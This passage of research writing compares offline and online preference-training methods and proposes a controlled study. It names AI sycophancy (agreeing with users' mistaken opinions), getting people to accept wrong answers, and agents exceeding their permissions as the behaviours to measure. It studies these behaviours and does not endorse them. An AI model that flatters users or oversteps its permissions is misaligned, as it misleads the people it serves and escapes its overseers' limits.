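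No controlled study seems to have compared offline and online methods on tests like these. At matched KL divergences, He and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, but they measured win rates instead. Blank and colleagues tested several offline losses for sycophancy, but no online preference method. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during DPO and by 11.7 during the online stage that followed, but the two stages used different prompts and rewards, so these results can't be used to compare the methods.

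A controlled study could train the same SFT model with DPO and with PPO on the same preference pairs, then choose checkpoints with equal win rates. It could measure how often people accept each model's wrong answers, how often each model gives in to a mistaken user, and how often each exceeds its permissions as an agent. This would show whether models with equal win rates differ in behavior that win rates don't measure.
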